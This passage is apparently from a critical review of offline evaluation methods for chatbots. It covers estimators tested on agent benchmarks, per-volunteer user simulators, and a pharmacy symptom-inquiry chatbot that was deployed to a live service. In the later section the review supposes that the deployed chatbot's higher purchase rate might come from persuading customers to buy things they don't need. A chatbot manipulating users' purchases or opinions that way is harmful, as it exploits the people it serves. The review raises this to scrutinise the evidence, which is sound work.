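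The new estimator was tested on four standard tasks for agents: answering questions by looking things up, doing science experiments in a text-based game, doing household chores in another, and buying products from a simulated online shop. The agents varied in quality because 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of their commands were replaced with random ones. In six comparisons, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The best older estimator averaged 0.48.

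This is encouraging for a method that never runs the new agent in the real environment, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five agents each, and three of the six correlations were not statistically significant. Most of the differences in quality came from adding random commands, and such differences are easier to detect than those between two competent models. The test also measured only whether the order was right, not whether the predicted scores were accurate.

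No people took part in the tests, and the environments had no preferences for an agent to change. The method nudges each prediction towards situations where the new agent would probably act as the logged agents did, which would need particular care with people. The nudge improved the rankings, and without it the correlation for the online shop fell from 0.90 to 0.30. But suppose a reader is equally likely to respond to the chatbot with a question or a complaint, and both the old and new agents would answer the question in one standard way and the complaint in any of ten equally likely ways. At full strength, which the tests did not use, the nudge would make the method predict the question ten times as often as the complaint, although the reader had not changed. Liu and colleagues present the adjustment as exact when the world model is perfect, but they drop the old agent's probabilities partway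 through the derivation.

Zhu and colleagues went further towards simulating particular people. Five volunteers chatted with role-playing characters and rated about a thousand replies each. The researchers trained a separate simulator on each volunteer's messages and had it write the next message in real conversations it had not seen. An AI judge then tried to pick the human message from a pair. It chose the simulator's message 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. It chose messages from a general-purpose model told to play the user 18 per cent of the time.

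The simulators therefore write convincingly like the volunteers. But the test used conversations with the original chatbots, so it could not show how the volunteers would react to a different one. The researchers then used the simulators to compare 16 models, and they acknowledge that they have no ranking of those models by the volunteers. A simulator that copies a volunteer's style and interests may still be much harder or easier to persuade than the volunteer.

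### From pharmacists' logs to a live service

In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on recorded conversations and then deployed it. Their public dataset contains 2,000 conversations in which pharmacists asked customers about their symptoms before recommending a medicine. They used 1,600 for training and 400 for testing.

At each point in a conversation, a language model reads the rest of the log and lists the useful facts the pharmacist went on to collect. Suppose a customer has a cold and a cough, and the pharmacist later learns that she has no fever and is coughing up yellow phlegm. The new chatbot gets full marks for asking about any of these facts, even if the pharmacist asked about them in a different order. Once the list is empty, the chatbot gets credit for stopping. Nobody has to guess how the customer would have answered, because the score depends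 only on the question.

Training raised the share of precisely targeted questions from 13 to 41 per cent for a small model and from 13 to 37 per cent for a larger one. The small model's rate of stopping at the right time rose from 16 to 93 per cent. The company then put a version of the larger model into a medication service with thousands of daily users and ran a four-week live test.

| | Offline test of the larger model | Live service |
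|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,600 conversations | Drawn from a dataset over 100 times as large |
| Quality of questions | Average score 0.64 out of 1 | 88% rated good |
| Completing the inquiry | Stopped correctly 88% of the time | 93% of the necessary information collected |
| Purchases | Not measured | 1.87 times the rate of a human service |

Wei and colleagues conclude that their offline measures are good proxies for success in the live service. The results are consistent with that conclusion but only weakly test it, because the live model had far more training data than the one evaluated offline and the two sets of measures are only analogous. A stronger test would compare offline and live scores for several versions, as Spotify did with 12 policies. The live test had a control group that used the previous model, but the paper reports no results for it. The reported increase in purchases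 is relative to historical data from a service staffed by people, so differences in the customers or the period could account for some of it.

The study shows that a company can train a usable chatbot on old conversations, but it provides much less evidence about influence. The purchase rate would rise whether the chatbot identified what customers need or persuaded them to buy things they don't, and the researchers don't report asking customers what they believed or wanted. The health-coaching study measured its users' confidence in their own abilities, but only at the start.

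Symptoms are also unusually well suited to this method. The customer already had yellow phlegm when the conversation began, and she would probably have said so whichever question came first. But an opinion can form during the conversation. The reader who asked about the tram may have had no view until the old model gave her a reason to support it. A program that read the later turns of her conversation would list her support among the facts to collect, and the new model would get full marks for asking about an opinion that she might never have formed while talking to it.
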